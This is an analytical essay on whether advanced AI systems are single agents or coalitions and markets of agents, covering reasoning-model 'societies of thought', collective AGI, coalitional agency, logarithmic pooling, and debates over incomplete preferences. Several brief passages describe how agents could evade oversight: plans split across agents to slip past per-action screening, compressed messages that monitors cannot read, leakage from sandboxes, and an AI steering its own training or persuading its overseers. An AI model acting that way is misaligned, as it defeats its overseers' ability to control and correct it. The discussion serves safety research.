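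The sandbox has its own problem, which the paper calls leakage. The market is useful only if its agents can affect the world outside, but each connection that lets them do so is also a possible way out. Human approval would help, but a busy market could produce more requests than people can read. Safety checks also cost money, so careless agents could undercut careful ones. The paper suggests that buyers may pay extra for certified agents, but some would probably prefer a cheaper, unsupervised market, so the scheme seems to need laws requiring agents to take part.

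Someone also has to run the identity register and the circuit breakers. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the patchwork of agents itself, could capture this infrastructure and use it as a weapon. Whoever could stop every agent would hold some of the power of a singleton, so the proposal relies on a fairly strong central authority to keep a decentralised system safe.

### Whether voices in a model's reasoning are agents

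Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue more broadly, in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, that intelligence has always been social, so more powerful AI will come from richer societies of people and machines. They say that past leaps in intelligence came from new ways of thinking together, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the wider economy, and in that sense the system was more intelligent than the scribe. They therefore want developers to build both agents and institutions for them, with the institutions having defined roles, like judge and jury, that constrain whoever fills them.

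The history is weaker evidence about AI than about people. Humans had to pool their thinking because an individual brain can't grow much, and most of what a person learns is lost at death unless they pass it on. A developer can train a larger model, or copy everything one model has learned into another. The comparison with a court also depends on the judge and the lawyers being different people. If the same model fills every role, it may make the same mistake in each.

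Their other main evidence comes from inside single models, in a study that two of the three co-wrote. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems to several models, including DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which are built on the same base. R1 is a reasoning model, trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering, and V3 is an ordinary model. Another language model then judged the written reasoning. R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely than V3's to pose and answer its own questions and 21 points more likely to shift perspective, after adjusting for the problem and the length of the text. When R1 had to rewrite a sentence, the judge found seven distinct perspectives in its reasoning, including one that objected to an added word.

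The researchers also tested whether conversational text causes better answers. In a smaller model trained on R1's outputs, they found an internal pattern linked to conversational exclamations such as "Oh!". They then tested the model on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and weakening it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. In separate training experiments, small models rewarded only for correct, properly formatted answers began to question themselves more without being told to.

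This is fairly good evidence that writing in a conversational style helps some models reason, but poor evidence that the models contain several agents. All the voices share one context and one sequential loop, so a sceptical voice has no information that the others lack, and it can't refuse to continue or act separately. The judge estimated the number of speakers well in transcripts of real debates with the names removed, but it would presumably also find several speakers in a play by one author.

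Much of the same behaviour also fits a single reasoner. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes R1 defining a problem, breaking it into parts and solving them, with checks and abandoned attempts along the way. Strengthening the "Oh!" pattern also made the smaller model check its work and backtrack more often. In the statistical analysis by Kim, Lai and colleagues, habits like these explain only about a fifth of the gain in accuracy, so something else about the conversational style may matter too. But explaining the results doesn't require a second agent, and in practice they may favour the unified-agent view, since a single instance got some of the benefits of a debate on its own.

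Evans and colleagues also describe agents that start copies of themselves, give each copy part of a problem and combine the results. Those copies count as agents, as the billing workers do. A voice within one chain of thought would need at least some lasting aim of its own to qualify. One sign of such an aim would be the same voice returning in later conversations and pushing for the same thing, even when the other voices disagreed.

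## The case that an agent can be made of agents

A company can have one strategy and thousands of employees with plans of their own. An investor can usually treat it as one agent, but a manager who wants to know why two departments are feuding has to look at the people. Some theorists think advanced AI will be similar, so whether it is one agent or many will depend on the level at which you look. They need to explain when a group counts as an agent in its own right, and how much of their own agency its members then keep.

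### Many copies of one general model

The AI researcher Richard Ngo described one such group in *AGIs as collectives* (2020). He expects developers who train a generally intelligent system to copy it many times to get more work out of it, and to let the copies share what they learn. He calls the result a collective AGI. He compares this to the rise of humans as chimpanzees might see it. Millions of humans took over the world by building on one another's knowledge, although no single human was clever enough to do it alone.

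Unlike Drexler's services or the members of a patchwork, every member of a collective AGI is generally intelligent, so it can switch roles and may have large-scale goals of its own. A collective also differs from a single mind with specialised modules, which developers train as a whole, shaping every module to serve one objective. In Ngo's collective, developers train each member separately, and members cooperate because it suits their own incentives. The billing project is closer to a collective AGI than to Drexler's services, since any of its thousand workers could take over as orchestrator.

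Developers already run copies on a larger scale than that. Soni (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. That figure doesn't measure how closely the agents work together. If most of them help different engineers with unrelated jobs, they form a collective only in a weak sense. Anthropic also said that it screens every action before an agent carries it out, and that it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or at least 21,000. Screening individual actions could still miss a harmful plan if its steps are divided among many agents and each step looks harmless on its own.

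Ngo compares the safety of a collective with that of a single AGI that can do the same amount of high-level work. People may be able to read the messages that members of a collective have to send each other, while the modules of one mind may develop private codes. Developers could make the messages easier to follow by limiting their length. One reader of the essay objected that a tight limit encourages compression, and well-compressed data looks like random noise to anyone who doesn't know how to unpack it.

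A collective may also be harder to retrain, because a group's score doesn't show which members raised or lowered it. Suppose worker 12 tries a new way of testing code and the unfamiliar format confuses the others. The group's score drops, so training teaches worker 12 to stop, even if the method would have raised the score once everyone had learned it.

Ngo guesses that a collective would pursue goals less single-mindedly than an equally capable single system, because its members may want different things. This argument is weaker for copies of one model, which start with the same goals and can differ only through later training or context. He also warns that competition between members could push the group towards dangerous behaviour. He is unsure which arrangement is safer, and thinks it depends mainly on how developers train the members.

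### When a group counts as an agent

Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, discusses whether an agent can be made of agents in *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), an edited conversation with Claude. He uses a practical test that the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. Something passes if attributing beliefs and desires to it helps to predict what it does. This helps with a corporation or an ant colony, but not much with a crowd in a shopping centre. Kulveit is interested in systems that pass the test on at least two levels at once, with a "superagent" made of subagents.

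The billing project probably qualifies as an agent made of agents. A customer can predict that the project will fix an invoice error by assuming it wants the invoices to be right. But a person has to know what each worker believes to predict that two of them will keep undoing each other's changes to the date format.

Kulveit thinks the field lacks a mathematical theory of agents made of agents, and compares this to the time before game theory, when people understood conflict and cooperation only informally. He wants the theory to use the same kind of object at every level. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract wouldn't meet this requirement, because a contract isn't an agent, so the same theorems wouldn't apply one level up. The objects must also represent goals and beliefs, and be able to describe real situations, such as a conflict between levels or a superagent that gains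 agency at its members' expense.

One reader responded with a toy model in which some groups have a joint goal and others don't. Two agents each choose heads, tails or the flip of a fair coin, and the outcome is the resulting pair of faces. In the model, an observer can attribute a goal to an agent only if its choice is uniquely best for some utility function and some beliefs. If both agents flip, the observer can attribute a goal to each separately, because flipping is best for an agent that expects its opponent to anticipate and exploit any fixed choice. But the observer can't attribute a joint goal to the pair. The two flips give each of the four outcomes a probability of 1/4, and the average of four utilities can't exceed the highest, so the pair would do at least as well by choosing its favourite outcome outright, which means flipping is never uniquely best.

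If both agents choose heads, the observer can attribute to them a joint goal of getting two heads, as easily as one can find a utility function for Shah's twitching robot. So the model is better at identifying groups that lack a joint goal than groups that have one in any interesting sense.

### What the members keep

Groups that pass Kulveit's test can treat their members very differently. He describes some human minds as internal dictatorships that suppress many of their motives, and others in which different desires trust the whole to look after them. He wants a theory that can express this difference, including what it would mean for a superagent to be kind to its subagents.

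Ngo's *Coalitional agency* (2024) makes a more specific proposal about what members keep. It starts from the problem that an agent's goals depend on its concepts, which change as it learns. A medieval believer who mainly wants to get to heaven may later conclude that heaven doesn't exist. The believer could then drop the aim or adapt it into something like avoiding torture in this life, since keeping it unchanged would mean acting on increasingly strained hypotheticals. Ngo expects intelligent agents to balance the pressure to organise their goals into a simpler system against the pressure to protect the goals they already have.

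Ngo models an agent's goals as subagents that understand their situation and look after their own interests. They bargain with a higher-level goal of making the whole set more systematic, and outside incentives affect the strength of each one's position. Even an unsophisticated goal can keep influence that it secured early, as childhood ambitions sometimes do in adults. Ngo also compares coalitional agents to the United States, which began as a coalition of states and still balances their rights against central power. He has since suggested that subagents could settle disagreements through prediction markets, auctions and votes.

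Ngo acknowledges that each assumption is open to doubt. Researchers still argue about how well whole AI systems understand their situation, so the assumption that their parts understand it is more speculative. Training might also change an AI's goals without giving its subagents any chance to bargain. Ngo replies that a capable AI could influence its own training by producing some of the data, choosing what to explore, or persuading the people in charge. The least secure assumption is that subagents can make binding agreements, since a mind contains nothing like a court to enforce them.

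If he is right, outside oversight could help even when an AI can evade it. A subagent that shares people's goals could gain bargaining power because it could warn people about the other subagents, even if it never did. So far, though, the case rests mostly on analogies with people and institutions.

### Which members to count

In AI systems, it is often unclear who the members of a coalition are. Kulveit's *The Pando Problem* (2025) is named after Pando, a grove in Utah of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks that share one root system. Each trunk is an individual in the sense that the others stay standing if it is cut down, but by some estimates the whole grove is the largest organism on Earth.

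Counting agents by weights, instances or personas gave different totals for the billing project. Kulveit adds that a model family can keep its name and character while its developer replaces the weights. A developer with enough examples of a character could probably also train a different model to reproduce it, so a character can outlast its original model. Similar training may also lead models from several companies to coordinate loosely, so that it is occasionally useful to speak of "the AIs" as one agent. Loi mentions experiments on whether models can adopt boundaries like these for themselves.

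*How to Count AIs* (2026) raises the same problem for legal liability. In its opening case, an agent starts seventeen copies of its model to work on a computer network, and it is unclear whether a court should count one agent or seventeen. A copy can include only the weights, or also the instructions, or even the whole conversation so far, and the more it includes, the harder it is to tell which agent is the original. An agent can also change gradually as its developer updates its weights and instructions, with no obvious point at which it becomes a new agent.

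The number of agents matters for safety because some schemes set AIs against each other, for example by having one check another's work. Game theory can predict what the players will do only after someone specifies who the players are. Kulveit suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the hands fence. It is easy to stage a fight but hard to have a real one, because one brain controls both hands and knows too much about what each will do. Two copies of a model are more separate than two hands, but a checker may still make the same mistakes as the copy it checks.

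A reader of *AGIs as collectives* proposed two tests to make the question more precise. The first is whether the parts have different final goals, which would give them reason to outwit each other. The second is whether two groups of computers would both keep pursuing goals if every cable between them were cut. The billing workers probably count as one agent by the first test, because they all want working software, and as many by the second, because each could carry on with its assignment if cut off. Neither answer is wrong. The first is needed to know whether the workers will collude, and the second to shut them down.

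### Agents as probability distributions

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, try to provide the kind of mathematics that Kulveit wants. They represent an agent as a probability distribution P over a finite set of outcomes, and the agent acts by drawing an outcome from P. The distribution represents goals as well as beliefs, since an agent gives high probability to the outcomes it tries to bring about. The agent's utility for an outcome o is log P(o). This choice reflects how developers train language models, which is largely by raising the log probability of real text.

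To combine n agents, give them non-negative weights β₁ to βₙ that add up to 1. The group's distribution is then

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z,

where Z is the sum of the products over all outcomes, so that the group's probabilities add up to 1. This is called logarithmic pooling, because it amounts to taking a weighted average of the members' log probabilities. A member that considers an outcome nearly impossible can come close to vetoing it. The result is another distribution, so the group is the same kind of object as its members and can join a larger group in turn.

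A member gains by joining if its expected utility is higher under the group's distribution than under its own:

Δᵢ = Σ P(o) log Pᵢ(o) − Σ Pᵢ(o) log Pᵢ(o) > 0.

Suppose two parts of a planning system decide when to release the billing software. Both strongly favour releasing it on schedule, but one's second choice is to release early and the other's is to release late. They have equal weights, so the rule multiplies the square roots of their probabilities.

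| | On schedule | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty member | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Cautious member | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Product of square roots | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Group, after dividing by Z = 0.96 | 0.9375 | 0.03125 | 0.03125 |

With natural logarithms, the hasty member on its own has an expected utility of 0.90 ln 0.90 + 0.09 ln 0.09 + 0.01 ln 0.01, or about −0.358. In the group, its expected utility is 0.9375 ln 0.90 + 0.03125 ln 0.09 + 0.03125 ln 0.01, or about −0.318. The hasty member gains about 0.040, and by symmetry so does the cautious member. Each gives up some chance of its second choice in return for a higher chance of the outcome they both like best.

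The result depends on how the distributions are combined. A simple average of the two would be 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and each member would lose about 0.088. Lee and colleagues prove that simple averaging can never make some members better off without making others worse off. Averaging is equivalent to picking a member at random and letting it decide everything.

With only two outcomes, logarithmic pooling can't benefit both members either. Let xᵢ be the probability that member i gives to the first outcome, and x the group's probability for it. The gain simplifies to

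Δᵢ = (x − xᵢ) log(xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ)),

and x always lies strictly between x₁ and x₂. If the members favour the same outcome, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, equal weights give a group probability of about 0.786. The less confident member gains about 0.075 and the more confident one loses about 0.250. If they favour different outcomes, the compromise moves each away from its favourite and both lose. A third outcome allows the members to agree on a favourite while disagreeing about the rest, as in the release example. It doesn't guarantee success, since some sets of agents can't all gain under any choice of positive weights.

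Lee and colleagues show that an agent can gain by joining a group while one of its own subagents loses. Their result is a precise version of one of the situations Kulveit wanted to describe.

Lee and colleagues also apply the theory to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a model to be helpful seems to make the opposite persona easier to elicit. If developers give a helpful component more weight but keep the model's overall behaviour almost unchanged, either similar components must lose weight or an opposed one must gain it to compensate. This result follows almost directly from requiring the behaviour to stay the same, so we can infer little from it about training that is meant to change behaviour substantially. They also prove that bringing out the bad persona and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than reinforcing the good one, for the same small change to the model. The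 proof relies on an approximation for small changes, and they didn't test the result on a trained model.

### Whether the theory could describe anything

One objection is that anything can be described as made of subagents. Lee and colleagues themselves prove that any probability distribution without zeros is the logarithmic pool of any number of different agents, with any weights, provided at least two are positive. For example, we learn nothing about a fair coin by describing it as an equal pool of one agent that gives heads 90% and another that gives tails 90%, yet the description is correct because √(0.9 × 0.1) is the same for both faces.

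The requirement that every member gains excludes the coin, because it has only two outcomes. It also excludes a fair die. All members can gain only if the group's distribution is less uncertain than each of theirs, and no distribution over six outcomes is more uncertain than a fair die's. But a system that satisfies this stricter definition may still have many possible decompositions, and the mathematics doesn't show which of them, if any, matches parts of a real network.

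Lee and colleagues accept this limit. They present the theory as a set of constraints that components would obey if they existed, and don't claim that the components correspond to circuits or personas in any particular model. That is a fair defence of the theorems, but it leaves the coalitional view without evidence from actual systems. To look for such evidence, researchers could search for internal components that keep pursuing the same outcome across many tasks, then check whether weakening one changes behaviour as the pooling rule predicts. Even that might not be enough, because, as Loi points out, finding an internal control for one tendency, such as flattery, doesn't show that researchers have found the boundaries of a mind.

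### Whether ideal reasoners would still merge

Another objection is that a coalition is only a stage on the way to a unified agent. The release example gives this some support. If the hasty member could choose its favourite outcome, it would release on schedule every time and get a utility of ln 0.90, or about −0.105, much better than it does in the group. It gains from joining only because agents in the theory must draw outcomes at random from their distributions.

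More generally, suppose subagents maximise expected utility and can agree to any plan, including lotteries between plans. If their plan doesn't maximise some weighted sum of their utilities, another plan would make all of them better off, and ideal bargainers would switch to it. With fixed weights, that sum is a single utility function, so a group that maximises it is a unified agent. The economist John Harsanyi reached a similar conclusion in 1955 by assuming that the group, like its members, satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.

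Ngo questions that assumption, drawing on the mathematician Scott Garrabrant's argument that the outcome of bargaining needn't satisfy the independence condition. Suppose two subagents share 100 hours of computing time and each values every hour equally. Maximising a weighted sum of their utilities with unequal weights gives all 100 hours to one of them. With equal weights, every division scores the same, so a tiny saving in cost could move every hour from one to the other. The subagents might want their group to prefer a fair coin toss to simply giving either of them everything, but independence rules that preference out.

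This example assumes that every hour is worth the same. If each extra hour is worth less to a subagent than the last, and both subagents value hours alike, an equally weighted sum favours an even split. More generally, the subagents have to agree on the weights. Subagents that can't inspect each other have reason to exaggerate what they need, and one that does badly under the agreed weights has reason to back out. The general argument assumes that neither problem arises, so it is a better description of what ideal bargainers would agree to than of what a real system will do.

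Ngo expects Yudkowsky to say that coalitions break down among agents much smarter than humans. Ngo answers that greater intelligence makes possible more bargains that benefit everyone, and makes old promises easier to keep. That explains how a powerful agent could honour its earlier goals without giving up much, but the agent still needs a reason to do so. Ngo suggests that an agent that breaks its past self's commitments can't expect its future self to keep its current ones. This gives it some reason to keep its earlier commitments while it relies on its future self, but much less once it can get what it wants immediately.

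## Whether a market of agents becomes a single agent

Markets look like a counterexample to the argument that ideal bargainers would merge into a single agent. Professional traders bargain constantly and are hard to cheat, yet a whole market may have no utility function. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, used this to argue in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that a committee of agents is often a better model of a capable system than a single utility function. He later changed his mind about markets, after Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that capable traders would make contracts that turn their market into one agent. The dispute is now about whether such contracts would work and whether an agent needs a complete ranking of outcomes to avoid wasting its opportunities.

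### Why a market can lack a utility function

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent with less than it had at the start, even though it willingly accepts each one. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a penny for each swap, and after three swaps will have the original drink and three fewer pennies. Many arguments that capable AI will have a utility function rely on the idea that others could money-pump an agent that lacks one.

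Those arguments have a gap because preferences can be incomplete, meaning that some pairs of options are neither ranked nor treated as equally good. For example, a diner might prefer any topping to plain cheese, but refuse to trade pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. If the diner thought the two were equally good, an extra penny would be enough to make them swap. With incomplete preferences, the diner may turn down the penny in both directions. Nobody can pump money out of this diner, because no series of trades the diner would accept leads back to the pizza they started with.

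A committee in which every member has a veto behaves the same way. If one member cares only about pepperoni and another only about mushrooms, the committee will keep whichever topping it already has. Wentworth explains that any preferences without cycles, over a finite set of options, match those of some committee like this, though it may need more than two members. A single agent with incomplete preferences can therefore behave exactly like a group.

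Traders in a market also have vetoes, since they can refuse any trade that would make them worse off. Suppose Alice and Bob own 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms between them. From p peppers and m mushrooms, Alice gets utility 2 ln p + ln m and Bob gets ln p + 2 ln m, so Alice cares more about peppers and Bob more about mushrooms. One more mushroom adds about 1/m to Alice's utility and one more pepper adds about 2/p, so she values a mushroom at p/(2m) peppers. Similarly, Bob values it at 2p/m peppers.

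| | Alice's peppers and mushrooms | Bob's peppers and mushrooms | Value of a mushroom to each | Offer of one pepper for one mushroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice richer | 80 and 50 | 20 and 50 | 0.8 peppers | They accept |
| Bob richer | 50 and 20 | 50 and 80 | 1.25 peppers | They refuse |

In each row, Alice and Bob agree on what a mushroom is worth, so they have nothing to gain by trading with each other. They own the same total in both rows, yet they respond differently to the same offer. When Bob is richer, they would accept the opposite trade and give up a pepper for a mushroom. No utility function over their total holdings can produce both choices. Economists say that such a market has no representative agent, meaning an imaginary single agent whose choices would match the market's. This depends on the traders having different tastes. If Bob had Alice's utility function, a mushroom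 would be worth half a pepper however they divided the goods.

The market's choices can therefore depend on its history. Suppose Alice starts with 50 peppers and 20 mushrooms, Bob starts with 20 peppers and 50 mushrooms, and one of them finds 30 of each before they trade. The first row of the table shows the result if Alice finds them, and the second row shows the result if Bob does. Wentworth calls the distribution of wealth a hidden state, because it affects which trades the market will accept but doesn't show up in prices or total holdings.

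An outsider still can't pump the market. In both rows, the traders have divided their goods so that neither can gain unless the other loses. If a series of trades left them with 99 peppers and 100 mushrooms, at least one of them would be worse off, and that trader would have refused one of the trades.

Wentworth concluded that competition removes systems that others can drain of resources, but does not obviously remove systems whose choices depend on their past. If so, evolution or a market could produce committees as easily as unified agents. He thought human behaviour was probably closer to that of a committee.

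### Why capable traders might make side deals

Soares replied that Wentworth was looking at the wrong outcomes. Alice and Bob care about who gets the peppers, so there is no reason to expect them to rank totals consistently. They could instead rank complete lists of who holds what, which would make the distribution of wealth part of the outcome rather than a hidden state.

Wentworth answered that the market would still leave many of these lists unranked and so pass up certain gains. Suppose an outsider offers to take 2 peppers from Alice and give Bob 5 mushrooms, then offers to take 5 mushrooms from Bob and give Alice 6 peppers. Alice vetoes the first offer and Bob the second. If they had accepted both, Alice would have gained 4 peppers and Bob would have lost nothing.

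Soares thought capable traders would find a way to get those peppers. Alice could promise Bob two of them, and both would be better off. In other cases they wouldn't need a side payment. Suppose a coin toss will determine whether they receive an offer that gives Alice $1,000 and costs Bob $1, or one that does the reverse. If they agree beforehand to accept either offer, each expects to gain $499.50. After the toss, one of them would rather refuse, so they have to agree before they know who will benefit.

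The same reasoning can remove the hidden state from the pepper market. If Alice and Bob are equally likely to find the extra food, they can insure each other by agreeing that Alice will get two-thirds of all the peppers and one-third of all the mushrooms, whoever finds them. Each trader's expected utility rises from about 11.75 to 11.91. If they also agree to accept any trade that raises the sum of their utilities, their choices maximise ln P + ln M, where P and M are the total numbers of peppers and mushrooms. A mushroom is then worth exactly one pepper to the group, whoever found the extra food. The market has become a unified agent, at least for choices about peppers and mushrooms.

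The traders' utility functions don't determine how they should split the gains. Doubling every number in Bob's utility function would leave his choices unchanged but double his weight in the sum. Soares accepted that the traders need something else to base an agreement on, such as a shared idea of what is fair.

He also granted that many existing systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding sure losses. Wentworth's examples included the organs of the body, which are unlikely to start making side deals over energy, and financial markets full of people who coordinate badly. Soares's claim was about how very capable agents would behave, so it could be true even though today's markets don't behave like one agent.

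### The pizza contract

In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) generalise Soares's reply. In their example, two people, John and David, share a pizza and sometimes get a chance to swap it for another. They swap only if both prefer the new topping. The last column below shows the sum of their utilities.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
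| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. We can't represent their joint preferences by giving unranked toppings the same number, because pepperoni and mushroom would then both have the same number as anchovy, even though both people prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete when one option is better than another and a third is unranked against both.

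Suppose half the time the pair has mushroom and is offered anchovy, and the other half it has anchovy and is offered pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap and David vetoes the second. They end up with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time, which gives John an expected utility of (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 and David (1 + 3)/2 = 2.

They can do better if each gives up a veto in return for the other doing the same. John agrees to let mushroom become anchovy, and David agrees to let anchovy become pepperoni. They now have anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half, so John's expected utility rises to (1 + 3)/2 = 2 and David's rises to (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5. They get anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni has replaced mushroom, which both like less. The contract also completes their ranking, in the same order as the sum of their utilities: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

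This simple version works because the two kinds of offer are equally common. Suppose the pair instead has mushroom a quarter of the time and anchovy three-quarters of the time. If both give up their vetoes, David loses anchovy more often than he gains it and his expected utility falls from 2.5 to 2.25, so he would refuse to sign.

Randomising solves the problem. When they sign, John gives up his veto, and a random draw gives David a one-third chance of giving up his. On average, anchovy then replaces mushroom as often as pepperoni replaces anchovy. They get anchovy three-quarters of the time, as before, and pepperoni the remaining quarter. Both gain 0.25. If the draw lets David keep his veto, anchovy and pepperoni stay unranked against each other, but both now rank above mushroom. The pair's preferences are no longer strongly incomplete, so a utility function can give anchovy and pepperoni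 the same number.

The same trick works for any strongly incomplete preferences, provided the relevant offers can occur. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a group that has made every beneficial agreement will have no strong incompleteness left. Its options will then fall into sets, where options in the same set are unranked against each other and every option in a higher set is ranked above every option in a lower one. Numbering the sets from worst to best gives a utility function.

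That function ranks definite outcomes, such as pizzas. A unified agent also needs consistent preferences over gambles, and these must satisfy the independence condition that Garrabrant doubts. The contract does not establish independence, so the argument does not prove that the group will maximise expected utility.

Wentworth and Lorell also assume that the traders value a topping for its own sake. Real traders care about what they can exchange it for later. If vegetarians are offering sausage pizzas for mushroom ones, even someone who dislikes mushroom should want one, though less as the time to trade runs out. The contract would then have to set a policy that responds to new information, which is harder to write than an agreement to give up a veto.

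Wentworth and Lorell ask why, if real markets have no representative agent, no intermediary is getting rich by arranging the missing contracts and keeping part of the gain. One answer is that finding the traders, working out terms and checking that everyone complies can cost more than the contract is worth. AI agents might reduce those costs considerably, so a market of AI agents could come closer to acting as one agent than a market of people does.

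### Whether avoiding waste requires a complete ranking

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that an agent can avoid the waste in the pizza example and still have incomplete preferences. This matters for his proposal to build AI systems that can rank outcomes in which they are shut down at the same time, but not outcomes in which they are shut down at different times. Such a system would have little reason to spend resources on delaying its shutdown, but this property wouldn't last if all capable agents completed their preferences.

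Thornley's objection can be illustrated with a single diner who cares about both John's and David's numbers but has no exchange rate between them. Wentworth and Lorell assume that this diner swaps only when the new topping is better by both numbers, without considering later offers. Thornley instead has the diner compare whole sequences of trades. The diner rejects a sequence if another available one is at least as good by both numbers and better by one, then chooses freely among the rest.

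Suppose the diner has mushroom and knows that offers of anchovy and then pepperoni will follow. The diner rules out keeping mushroom because pepperoni is available and better on both scales. The diner therefore accepts the anchovy, and can then keep it or take the pepperoni. This requires no contract, and the diner still does not rank anchovy against pepperoni.

Wentworth replied that agents often don't know which trades they will be offered. Thornley answered that they can treat an uncertain future as a gamble. Suppose the diner thinks there is a 60% chance that an offer of pepperoni will follow the anchovy. Accepting the anchovy, and the pepperoni if it comes, has an expected value of 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2 on John's scale and 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4 on David's. Mushroom scores 2 and 1, so the diner should accept. If the chance is 40%, the gamble scores 1.8 and 2.6, which is worse than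 mushroom on John's scale and better on David's, so neither choice is a mistake.

Thornley adds that an agent that can't foresee later trades won't feel any pressure to change either, because it won't know what it missed. A designer, or a training process that rewards results over many trades, could still complete such an agent's preferences. Wentworth and Lorell mention this possibility, which is probably the most relevant one for AI. But a designer who wants incomplete preferences could also try to train for those.

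Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, gives a formal version of Thornley's objection. Under Petersen's rule, an agent finds the plans that are acceptable at the time of choosing, drops any that was already worse than another of them at an earlier step, and may follow any that remain. For example, a diner who has swapped pepperoni for anchovy won't go on to swap the anchovy for mushroom, because keeping the pepperoni would have been better than ending up with mushroom. Petersen proves that this rule lets an agent with incomplete preferences avoid every certain loss and take every certain gain. The result also covers choices under uncertainty. If the agent makes a fresh plan at each step, the proof requires that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. A version in which the agent reasons backwards from the end doesn't need that condition.

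The rule might still complete the agent's preferences gradually, as each choice rules out others. Petersen argues that this won't happen if the agent has considered all possible offers in advance. Unexpected new options can remove some of the agent's freedom, but Petersen proves that this loss is limited when there are no chance events and the options divide into classes, where the agent can rank everything within a class and nothing across classes. At least one option from each class then remains a free choice. Mushroom and pepperoni form one class and anchovy forms another, so pepperoni and anchovy would both remain open. The full pizza menu doesn't divide like this, because the agent prefers sausage to every other topping.

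Wentworth was not persuaded, because he thought Petersen's agent completes its preferences all at once when it picks a plan. The original pizza example, with equally common offers, shows why this objection is hard to dismiss.

| Plan | Toppings, each half the time | John's scale | David's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | Mushroom, anchovy | 1.5 | 2 |
| Accept both swaps | Anchovy, pepperoni | 2 | 2.5 |
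| Accept only anchovy | Anchovy, anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Accept only pepperoni | Mushroom, pepperoni | 2.5 | 1.5 |

A diner who follows Petersen's rule will never refuse both swaps, because accepting both is better on each scale. The rule allows any other plan, but each of those plans also fits a complete ranking. Accepting only anchovy fits David's ranking, accepting only pepperoni fits John's, and accepting both fits a ranking by the sum of the two scales. Someone who watched the diner carry out one of these plans couldn't tell that the diner's preferences were incomplete.

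Petersen replied that a choice between unranked plans doesn't create a preference for the chosen one. If the diner faced the same situation next week, it might pick a different plan. The distinction matters for predicting what the diner will do, and for keeping an AI system from preferring one of two outcomes.

But the further ahead the diner plans, the less freedom it has to vary. Suppose it accepts only pepperoni in the first week and only anchovy in the second. Its average scores are 1.75 and 2.25. Accepting both swaps in both weeks would give 2 and 2.5, so a diner that had foreseen both weeks would reject the mixed plan. As with ideal bargainers, if the diner can randomise, any plan that no other plan beats will maximise some weighted sum of the scales. An agent that planned its whole future at once would therefore act as if it had fixed weights, though it could have chosen different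 ones at the start.

So Thornley and Petersen are right that an agent can avoid waste without having complete preferences. Wentworth is also right that a very far-sighted agent may behave much the same either way. The imaginary diner can follow its plan without ever choosing something it likes less, because it doesn't rank anchovy against pepperoni. But David, in the market, prefers his anchovy and would rather break the agreement when the time comes to give it up.

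### What can prevent an agreement

Traders may fail to agree if they have different beliefs. Let x be the share of the time that the pair has mushroom. If both give up their vetoes, John expects to gain 2 − 3x and David 3x − 1, so both gain only when x is between one-third and two-thirds. If John believes that x is 0.8 and David believes that it is 0.2, each expects to lose 0.4. Randomising can't help, because each would want the other to give up his veto at least twice as often as he gives up his own. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the pair could still use bets or insurance, but betting will shift influence towards whoever wins.

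Agreement can also fail when both sides know that a deal would help them. If John and David randomise which vetoes they keep, John could get as much as 2.25 while leaving David with the 2 he already has, or David could get as much as 2.75 while leaving John with 1.5. Each has a reason to hold out for a better share, and if neither gives way, they keep their vetoes.

Private information makes this worse. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and it is uncertain whether they should trade, no voluntary system can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. If each valuation is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1, the best possible system completes a sale only when the buyer values the item at least 25 cents more than the seller does. AI agents might partly avoid the problem by letting each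 other inspect their code or records. But an agent's owner may not want competitors to see these, and inspecting a neural network's weights doesn't yet reliably reveal the agent's goals.

Even a good agreement can fail if someone would gain by breaking it. In the pepper market, the insurance contract requires Alice to give Bob about 13 peppers and 17 mushrooms if she finds the extra food. Without a court or another way to enforce the contract, she may prefer to keep them.

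Repeated dealings can sometimes replace enforcement. Suppose one broken promise ends the pizza contract for good. John or David gives up 1 unit of utility on the day he keeps a promise, and the contract is worth 0.5 units per round to each of them. They will keep their promises only if they expect at least two more rounds on average, so the chance of another round must always be at least two-thirds. A trader that expects to be replaced soon has much less reason to cooperate. Repetition also can't give a trader a reason to keep a promise that would destroy it, since nobody could compensate it later.

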